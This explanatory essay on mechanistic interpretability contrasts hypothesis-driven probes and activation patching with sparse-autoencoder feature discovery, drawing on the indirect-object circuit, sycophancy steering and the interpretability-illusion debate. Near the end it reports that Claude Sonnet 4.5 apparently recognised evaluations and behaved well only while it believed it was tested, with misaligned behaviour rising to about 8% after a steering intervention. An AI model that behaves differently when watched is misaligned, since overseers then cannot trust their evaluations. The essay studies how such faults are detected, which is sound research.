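# Unsupervised feature discovery and hypothesis-driven investigation of model internals

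## The two ways of studying a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. The field exists because developers don't write those computations by hand. They design a training procedure, which sets the values of billions of parameters. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

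Researchers disagree about where to begin studying a model's internals. In targeted, or hypothesis-driven, investigation, they first name a concept or behaviour, such as "text in French" or "refuses the request", and then test whether and how the model represents it. In open-ended search, or unsupervised discovery, they use a method to break the model's internal numbers into candidate units and only then ask what each unit stands for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, similarly describes targeted work as identifying "network components for given roles" and open-ended work as identifying "the roles of network components".

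### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, a layer works in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, and the model uses its final value to predict the next token. Researchers can read any of these numbers and overwrite them while the model is running.

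The MLP contains neurons, units that each produce a single number per token, and a neuron is the obvious place to look for a concept. Barez and colleagues illustrate a human-readable neuron with a hypothetical one that is strongly active on the word "blue", is near zero everywhere else, and pushes the output towards talk of blue things when its activation is raised. Many neurons are harder to read. The same neuron may be active on several kinds of text with nothing evident in common, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

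Many researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list of numbers. They treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector in that space, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across all the numbers. Researchers take movement along it to mean more or less of some property. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, whose weak form is that some concepts correspond to directions and whose strong form is that all of them do. The weak form has a good deal of support. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

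A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another. Under the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out in an early form, a model stores more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Suppose a model has one number to record two properties, say "in French" and "mentions a dog". It adds 1 for French and subtracts 1 for a dog, so a positive total means French, a negative total means a dog, and zero means neither. The code fails only on a French text that mentions a dog, because the two contributions cancel. If each property occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, this happens in about one text in ten thousand. Overlap therefore causes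 few errors when properties are rare, and more as they become common.

The same example shows how testing for a named concept can mislead. To detect "French" from that one number, a readout must give the same output for "dog" and "neither" and a different one for "French", which no linear readout can do. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of the variation in either property, however rare the two are. A poor score on a linear test is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent.

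Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since directions that outnumber the neurons must share them. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a model stores two properties on two separate neurons and training rotates the two directions by 45 degrees, each neuron becomes active for both properties, even though the directions are still at right angles.

The case against using single neurons as units is also less settled than it looked a few years ago. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted about a million directions from Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet and compared a random subset of them with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the directions, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also inspected 50 random neurons by hand and found that they were typically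 active in several unrelated contexts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested neurons on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". Earlier comparisons had mostly measured the MLP's output after the MLP compresses it for the residual stream. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before that compression and needed about a hundred times fewer units. With a better method for ranking the neurons, some 200 of them reproduced almost all of the model's behaviour on the task, which is about as compact as the learned directions that researchers had proposed as a replacement. This is strong evidence that a few neurons can carry a behaviour, but weaker evidence that a person can read each of those neurons, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement may take part in much else.

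### Five tools

Most work on either side relies on five techniques.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict whether a concept is present. If the probe is linear, its weights form a direction.

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Researchers might take an activation from "The capital of Italy is", insert it into a run on "The capital of France is", and check whether the answer moves from Paris to Rome. If it does, that activation carries information about which country the prompt names. The test doesn't detect information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

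A dictionary is a very large set of units and directions that a method learns from activations without anyone specifying concepts. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units. Each unit is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". A language model usually writes the latent's label, a short description based on the texts where the latent is most active.

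Steering means adding a direction to activations during a run to change the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Strong steering can also ruin the text, so the strength needs a limit. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) steered for flattery-like behaviour at strengths chosen to keep unclassifiable replies to 10% or less.

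Ablation means removing a unit or direction to see what depends on it. Researchers set its value to zero or to its average over many texts. Setting it to zero is simpler, but may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so any change in the output may reflect that unusual state rather than the loss of the unit or direction.

Probes and dictionaries only read activations. Patching, steering and ablation change them, so only these three can show that the model's output depends on what the researchers found.

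### One flattering chatbot, two teams

In this invented example, a company's chatbot flatters its users by calling weak essays excellent and doomed business plans promising. Two teams study its internals.

The targeted team writes several hundred pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same weak essay, but the reply overpraises it in one and judges it fairly in the other. The team trains probes at every layer to tell the two apart, takes the direction from the best probe, and subtracts it while the chatbot answers new users. If the flattery drops and the replies stay sensible, the team has learned where the model represents this kind of flattery and that the replies depend on it. If nothing changes, the team still learns something, because it stated in advance what it expected. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) did much the same with real models.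 It first used probes to find where a model represents sycophancy, the field's word for telling users what they want to hear, and then steered along the probes' directions to measure the effect.

The targeted team can miss causes that its pairs don't test. The chatbot may praise essays because it has inferred that the writer is a child, and the team could miss this if no pair varies the writer's age. Flattery may also be several behaviours. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites an expert survey by Sharma and colleagues to support the view that "sycophancy" covers distinct behaviours, and a study that separates genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. A team that pools these behaviours may get a direction that fits none of them well. A negative result can also mislead. The same paper describes work in which probes could detect sycophancy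 in the residual stream, but steering succeeded only in a small subset of attention heads in the middle layers. A team that steered only the residual stream would have wrongly concluded that it could not steer the behaviour.

A general worry about targeted tests is that they find only what someone expected. Sharkey and colleagues raise this about probes, which need labelled examples and so can only test for concepts that someone has already specified precisely. They also criticize "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers pick tasks that are easy to define and study, and so give a misleading picture of how hard other tasks would be.

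The dictionary team trains a dictionary on the chatbot's activations instead of writing pairs. It then runs the chatbot on ordinary conversations and lists the latents that are more active when the replies are flattering. This gives the team possible causes that it didn't have to think of first. The list might include "effusive praise", which anyone would have guessed, but also "the writer is a child" or "customer-service script", which the targeted team never thought to test.

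Unsupervised feature discovery can miss the feature that matters, because the dictionary may not contain it. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text had them. A dictionary trained on web text might likewise lack a latent for flattering the user. Labels can also mislead. A latent labelled "flattery" may be active when a novel describes a courtier but play no part in how the chatbot treats its users. Templeton and colleagues found latents for sycophancy, deception and bias, and showed that changing such latents changed the output. But they warned against reading too much into the mere existence of a latent, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

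Unsupervised feature discovery can produce latents that are unused or misleading. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 34 million latents, and roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Some active latents match no concept that people have words for, and others may have a clear label but no effect on the model's output.

### Where a candidate comes from and how researchers confirm it

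An explanation such as "the chatbot flatters because this direction is high in layer 20" has to be found and then shown to be right, and arguments between the two camps often treat these steps as one. The usual vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "confirmation" for testing known concepts and contrasts it with discovery, which makes it sound as though targeted work yields confirmed results and open-ended search yields raw material. But the targeted team's probe direction is only a candidate, just like the dictionary team's latent, and the same interventions can confirm or refute either one. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only for generating hypotheses. They also complain that the field has commonly treated hypotheses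 as conclusions, a criticism that applies to both camps.

Templeton and colleagues' work on code errors shows the two stages separately. They gave the model a short Python function with a misspelt variable name and looked at which latents were active. One was active almost continuously once the error appeared. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero, and on invalid input to a function. It stayed inactive on a misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. The label "errors in code" was by then well supported, but the evidence only showed when the latent was active. To find out what it did, the researchers changed its activation. When they raised it on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the result that the code would have returned without the bug.

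"Confirmed" can itself mean several things. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, which the flattery example can illustrate.

| Level of claim | What would support it for a flattery direction |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some readout of the activations predicts flattery better than a guess made without them |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of readout, such as a linear probe, recovers flattery to a set accuracy |
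| Identification | The method recovers the direction along which the model stores flattery, and not merely one that predicts about as well |
| Functional substitution | The chatbot behaves as before when researchers replace its activations with a reconstruction |
| Causal deployment | Steering or ablating the direction changes the flattery by the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it |

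Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the levels below it. A linear probe that works supports a claim near the top of the table. A dictionary that rebuilds activations well enough for the chatbot to run on them supports functional substitution, but only for the dictionary as a whole. Any single latent may still not do what its label suggests. Neither team has explained the flattery until it intervenes, and a careful team would then predict the chatbot's replies in situations the team had not yet tried.

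The same researchers often work in both ways. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate tasks in which the concept is an input from tasks in which it is an output, and one project can easily include both. Templeton and colleagues made a targeted choice to study bugs, but took their candidate from a dictionary. Many studies of circuits, the small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, also begin with a task that a person has defined, and some then use latents as the components. If the invented dictionary team wanted to pursue "the writer is a child", it would next use the targeted team's method and write pairs of conversations that differ only in the writer's apparent age. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that follows this sequence on its own, using one loop to select candidate features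 from scratch and another to refine the explanation of each.

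## Testing a chosen concept with probes and activation patching

A team that suspects a model represents some concept usually begins with a probe, because probes take little compute and quickly show whether the activations contain any information about it. The team then patches activations to find out whether the output depends on that information.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose the concept is "text in French" and the team wants to look for it at layer 10. It collects a few thousand passages and labels each one 1 if it is in French and 0 if it is not. It runs the model on all of them and saves the layer-10 activation of the last token. Each passage has now become a list of numbers, $h$, with a label attached. A linear probe converts the list into a probability:

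$$p(\text{French}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $w \cdot h$ is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

Difference in means is a simpler variant that needs no such fitting. The team averages the activations of the French passages, averages those of the others, and subtracts the second average from the first. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for French and (1, 1) for the rest, the direction would be (2, 0). The halfway point between the averages, (2, 1), scores 4 along that direction, so the team would call any passage that scores above 4 French. The method has no weights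 to tune to quirks of the training passages, but it ignores how the numbers vary together, so it may classify less well. Any accidental difference between the two sets of passages also becomes part of the direction.

The team tests the probe on passages that were not used in training. Its accuracy needs a baseline, because if nine passages in ten are French, a probe that always answers "French" is right 90% of the time. The test passages also need to differ from the training passages in more than wording. If every French passage in both sets came from a newspaper and every English one from a novel, a probe that detects newspapers would do well on both.

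### Patching an activation and measuring the effect

In activation patching, researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on an altered prompt that differs only in the property under test. They then copy an activation from the altered run into the clean run to try to change the model's answer to the clean prompt.

Often the answer shifts without flipping, so researchers need a graded measure. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define the effect of a patch as the fraction of this difference that the patch removes:

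$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose that, on the clean prompt "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model assigns a logit of 15.0 to "Mary" and 11.5 to "John". The logit difference is 3.5, so the model favours "Mary" by odds of about 33 to 1. If a patch changes the logits to 14.1 and 12.7, the difference falls to 1.4, and the effect of the patch is (3.5 − 1.4) / 3.5, or 60%. An effect of 100% would mean the two names were tied, a larger effect would put "John" ahead, and a negative effect would mean the patch had increased the lead of "Mary". Some teams instead divide by the gap between the logit differences of the clean and altered runs, so that 100% means the patch fully reproduced the altered run's logit difference.

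At 60% the model still answers "Mary", with odds of about 4 to 1. Under a stricter measure, interchange accuracy, a patch succeeds only if the model then gives the answer the hypothesis predicts, so this patch would fail. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences like this one for what was then, to their knowledge, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on a task they called indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who receives the object. They chose the task partly because a person can write down an algorithm for it, which is to find the names, discard the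 one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

The researchers then worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from that head to the output. The altered prompts kept the templates but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Three heads in the last layers stood out because patching them cut the logit difference sharply. The researchers hypothesized that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. They checked this separately by passing names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of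 the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Next they patched the paths into the name movers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steered the name movers away from the repeated name, and earlier heads supplied those four with the information that a name had occurred before. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. One class pushed the output away from the right answer. Another, the backup name movers, copied names to the output only when the researchers disabled the regular name movers. They found the backups because disabling all the regular ones at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

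Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so this test did not favor the fuller circuit. They tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the two still had similar logit differences. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, but not when the researchers searched for sets that would produce a mismatch. The largest gap they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

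Their most persuasive evidence came from testing a prediction that if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence about Mary, for instance that she had enjoyed her day, between the opening words and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers conceded that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

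The study acknowledged gaps, and later work found more. The circuit contains no MLPs. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these left the model unable to do the task, and nobody had explained why. The circuit also accounts for the choice between two names better than for the whole prediction, since the model gave the right name a probability of only 49% on average. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small completed the sentence correctly on 79.7% of prompts.

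Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, found that the signal about which name comes first is spread more widely than the circuit diagram suggests. Patching the learned signal in the residual stream after layer 8 gave an interchange accuracy of about 70%, but no single head in that layer got above 0%. The two heads that the original study had singled out there reached less than 20% together. Interchange accuracy gives no credit for partial shifts, so the two heads may still matter even though they are not enough on their own. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested prompts that repeat the indirect object two or three times. The original circuit behaved unexpectedly, but its heads kept their functions, and the model needed only some extra connections between them. The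 evidence therefore supports the roles of the heads better than the claim that they form one fixed circuit.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

With enough capacity and labels, a probe can learn a task the model doesn't perform, and a high score then reflects the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to tag words with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, a language model older than GPT-2. Then they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task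 selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real task, but its score on random tags shows that it could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0) than on real ones (92.3). Shrinking the hidden layer helped reliably, but dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not. The control also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was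 more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that a probe can identify the word more easily there.

In a control task in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper explains that control tasks attribute all success on random labels to the probe, when some of it may come from what the model's activations contain.

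Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. An intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses the property.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

Interventions can mislead too, particularly when researchers patch a single direction and not a whole component. Let $h$ be the activation in the clean run, $h'$ the activation in the altered run, and $v$ a direction of length 1. Patching along $v$ replaces only the amount of $v$ in the activation:

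$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Researchers seldom know the direction $v$ beforehand. Distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2023) adjusts $v$ until patching along it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Because the search optimises only for this effect, it may find a direction that the model doesn't normally use to produce it.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the danger with a tiny network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first hidden number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third connects input to output.

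Suppose the network runs on 1, with 5 as the altered input. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the first number gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching the second replaces zero with zero. But patching along the diagonal between them, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$, does change the output. The amounts along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying their difference by $v$ adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the altered input. A researcher who checked only the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along $v$, when the patch has moved variation from the first number, which the output ignores, into the second, which is normally zero.

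Transformer MLPs leave plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP compresses 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect later layers or the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that stores which name comes first, both in the layer-8 MLP, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and in the residual stream after layer 8.

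| What they patched | Effect in the layer-8 MLP | Effect in the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the researchers remove the part that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole MLP does nothing useful. They also find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which cannot have learned anything about names.

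Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" and argued that the test for it also rules out good directions. In the tiny network, the third hidden number is the true route, but part of that direction has no effect on the output. When they removed that part and patched along the remainder, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on scaling, though. The remainder is shorter than length 1, and Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction using a vector of length 1. With the remainder rescaled to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but expect it to widen the gap. The example is also too small to show that the test works, because with a single output number the diagonal direction leaves the same remainder and passes too.

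They objected to how the GPT-2 evidence was measured. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find anything, and they pointed out that the graded measure can report a 50% effect when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair criticism of the formula in general, but it applies less here because the average logit difference started at about 3.5, and removing 46.7% of that cuts the odds from roughly 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also noted that several components often share a signal, so that three such patches together would change the answer.

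Both groups agree that GPT-2 small does not store the position of the names in the layer-8 MLP and that the residual stream after layer 8 is a much better candidate. They disagree about whether an intervention counts as an explanation if it produces the predicted output by a route the model does not normally use. Such an intervention can be enough for controlling the model, but it does not show how the model normally arrives at its answer.

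The practical lesson is to compare any learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this comparison as its baseline and reports that even the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the full patch, at 140.7% against 123.6%. So part of a good direction's effect may also come from the search that found it. The paper adds that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway while making a change no larger than the natural difference between two runs, so checking for abnormally large activations won't catch the problem.

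### Many explanations for one behaviour

The tests can support several incompatible explanations at once, as well as a single wrong one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to enumerate every circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly when run alone, and on average about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

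They also worked in the other direction, which is closer to what a targeted team does. They wrote down two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under patching. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange accuracy, and together they matched 159 locations in the network.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of valid circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. These counts treat any difference in neurons or connections as a different explanation, so they overstate how many explanations differ in substance, though the two algorithms that both passed do. It is unclear whether these results apply to language models, which learn far more tasks with far more components. Méloux and colleagues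 present their results as a challenge to anyone who thinks the problem of multiple valid explanations disappears at scale, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, under two assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them is flexible enough. Researchers use this map to test whether a network implements an algorithm, by translating the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values. The map is linear in distributed alignment search, but the definition of a match does not require that. The proof assumes that every input produces a different activation at a given layer, and that the later layers can produce any output from some activation there. A sufficiently flexible map can then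 identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate value for that input, and assign that value to the activation.

In experiments with non-linear maps, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task. So did the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the map's complexity may be informative even when the accuracy is not.

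The proof no longer applies if the maps must be linear, but researchers must then assume that the model stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the restriction on the grounds that no pretrained large language model is known to use a causal variable stored non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some that way. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode some concepts non-linearly. Both can be true, since a model might encode a concept non-linearly without using it as a step in a computation. However, researchers can't use a linear test to find out which variables it misses.

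### Where a team's expectations get in

Each of these failures becomes more likely when a team expects to succeed, and that expectation can bias a study at several points, starting with the choice of concept. Targeted tests miss concepts that nobody thought of, and the choice also skews what people conclude from the concepts they do test. Wang and colleagues picked a task with an algorithm that people can state, then found heads that fit its steps. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test, so researchers propose a few by hand. A team that proposes one algorithm and sees it pass has learned little about which others would also have passed.

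A dataset can carry the same expectation even when the concept is a good one. Every sentence in the original indirect-object set repeats exactly one name, so "the person who isn't giving the object" and "the name that occurs once" always pick out the same answer. The researchers therefore couldn't use those sentences to tell which rule the model follows. They could use the sentences that repeat both names, and the model's errors on those suggest that it relies heavily on repetition. The flattery example would have the same problem if all the flattering replies were longer than the fair ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a related problem in circuit discovery, where swapping in different but equivalent examples of a behaviour can produce a substantially different circuit.

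The bias that is hardest to see afterwards comes from when a team stops testing. After a failed test, people look for a bug, try another layer or rewrite the prompts, whereas a successful test usually goes into the paper. If a team tries 12 layers, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 46% chance of at least one success even if there is nothing to find. Wang and colleagues kept testing after two of their three completeness checks suggested that the circuit was complete. If they had stopped there, they would have reported it as complete. In the MLP experiment, a team that stopped at the 46.7% effect would have reported that layer 8's MLP stores the position of the names. People who label latents are similarly tempted to stop once a test succeeds.

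### Remedies and how well they work

Rival hypotheses are most useful when they predict different results. Wang and colleagues tested whether the signal that keeps the name movers off the repeated name encodes which name to avoid or which position to avoid. They built prompts that kept one kind of information and reversed the other, and found that both mattered but position mattered more. An untrained network is also a useful comparison, because an explanation that fits random weights equally well doesn't describe what the model learned. Rival hypotheses help less when no available test can distinguish them, as with the two XOR algorithms.

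Control tasks can detect memorisation, provided they match the shortcut a probe might take. Giving each word a random tag suits part-of-speech probes, but other probes may take other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer. Patching in states from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the same labels, shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average gain in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The probes had learned something besides position, but this control doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

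Fixing predictions in advance deals with the stopping problem. Before running anything, a team writes down the layer, the measure, the threshold, and the result that would count against its hypothesis. This also suits the goal Sharkey and colleagues set for the field, which is to know enough about a model's mechanisms to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs. But a correct prediction can still mislead if the test is flawed. A team that had predicted a large effect from a learned direction in the layer-8 MLP would have been right and still misunderstood the model.

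Testing on new data catches overfitting but has a similar limit. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that the search had not used, and found that a search trained on only a few names did overfit. Wu and colleagues criticized another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, for overfitting, because it learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that pair. But the misleading MLP direction kept its 46.7% effect on the held-out sentences, and it took a patch of the whole MLP to expose it.

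## The argument that targeted tests miss what nobody thought of

In an old joke, a policeman finds a drunk man hunting for his keys under a street lamp. The man says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here. The joke is behind the term "streetlight interpretability", which Sharkey and colleagues apply to research on conveniently easy tasks. It fits targeted investigation in general too, since a team that tests only the concepts it can name searches only the ground it can already see. In steps, the argument is:

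1. A test gives a verdict only on the concept it names.
2. Researchers can name only the concepts they can imagine and the behaviours they have already seen.
3. The most serious faults in a model may be ones that nobody has named.
4. Researchers therefore need some method that proposes candidates by itself.

Sharkey and colleagues make the first point of this argument, though only about probes. The worry about faults nobody has thought of is older. In *Interpretability* (2021), a prompt for researchers seeking grants, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah divided the possible safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown problems. He wanted research that would let auditors catch "unanticipated safety problems".

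His fellow co-founder Dario Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict its harmful behaviours, and so struggle to rule them out. He gave the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, which people can discover only by trying them. He hoped for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems. But he did not compare targeted tests with open-ended search, and such a scan could in principle consist of thousands of targeted tests. His essay therefore supports the worry about unforeseen faults better than it supports any particular way of finding them.

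The fullest case for using an unsupervised method to find candidate concepts comes from Peng and colleagues. They contrast dictionaries with concept bottleneck models, networks in which each unit stands for a concept chosen before training. A human expert or a language model can write the list of concepts, but either one has to know a concept already to include it. A dictionary needs no such list, so researchers can use it to find which concepts predict an outcome without having guessed any of them.

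### How well the premises hold

The claim that a test provides evidence only about the concept it targets is mostly right, but targeted work does produce surprises. Wang and colleagues were not looking for the backup heads they found in GPT-2 small. Such surprises tend to be closely related to the behaviour under study, though, so a team studying pronouns is unlikely to discover a model's tendency to sabotage code.

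A more worrying possibility is that a test targets the right fault and still fails to detect it. Neel Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The subtracted direction might itself have pushed the model towards misbehaving, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks unlikely but treats as a confounder to check. If the team is right, the original tests failed because they didn't measure whether the model took the situation to be real. A targeted method then exposed the failure, once people had become suspicious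 of such a good score.

The list of named concepts is short partly because people haven't thought of more, and partly because each one takes work to test. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes for just four concepts and validated each on 360 to 600 hand-labelled examples. Its researchers hope to automate the work so that others can train many probes with little effort. This limit is likely to loosen, since automation would lengthen the list and a language model can suggest thousands of further concepts in an afternoon.

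Tests miss some faults that researchers have already thought of. For example, a model might tell users what it believes is correct, or what it expects them to believe is correct. The two habits produce the same answer whenever the user is right. To tell them apart, researchers need questions on which they know the user is wrong, and on the hardest questions they may not know. An open-ended method could help by showing which mechanism the model uses.

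Nobody can directly measure whether the worst faults are unnamed, because unnamed faults can't be counted. The record so far is mixed. People had theorized for many years about models that behave differently under test before anyone saw more than minor signs of it in 2025. Lying and power-seeking, which Amodei wants his scan to find, are also faults people have already named. Jailbreaks are a well-known category, but nobody can list them all.

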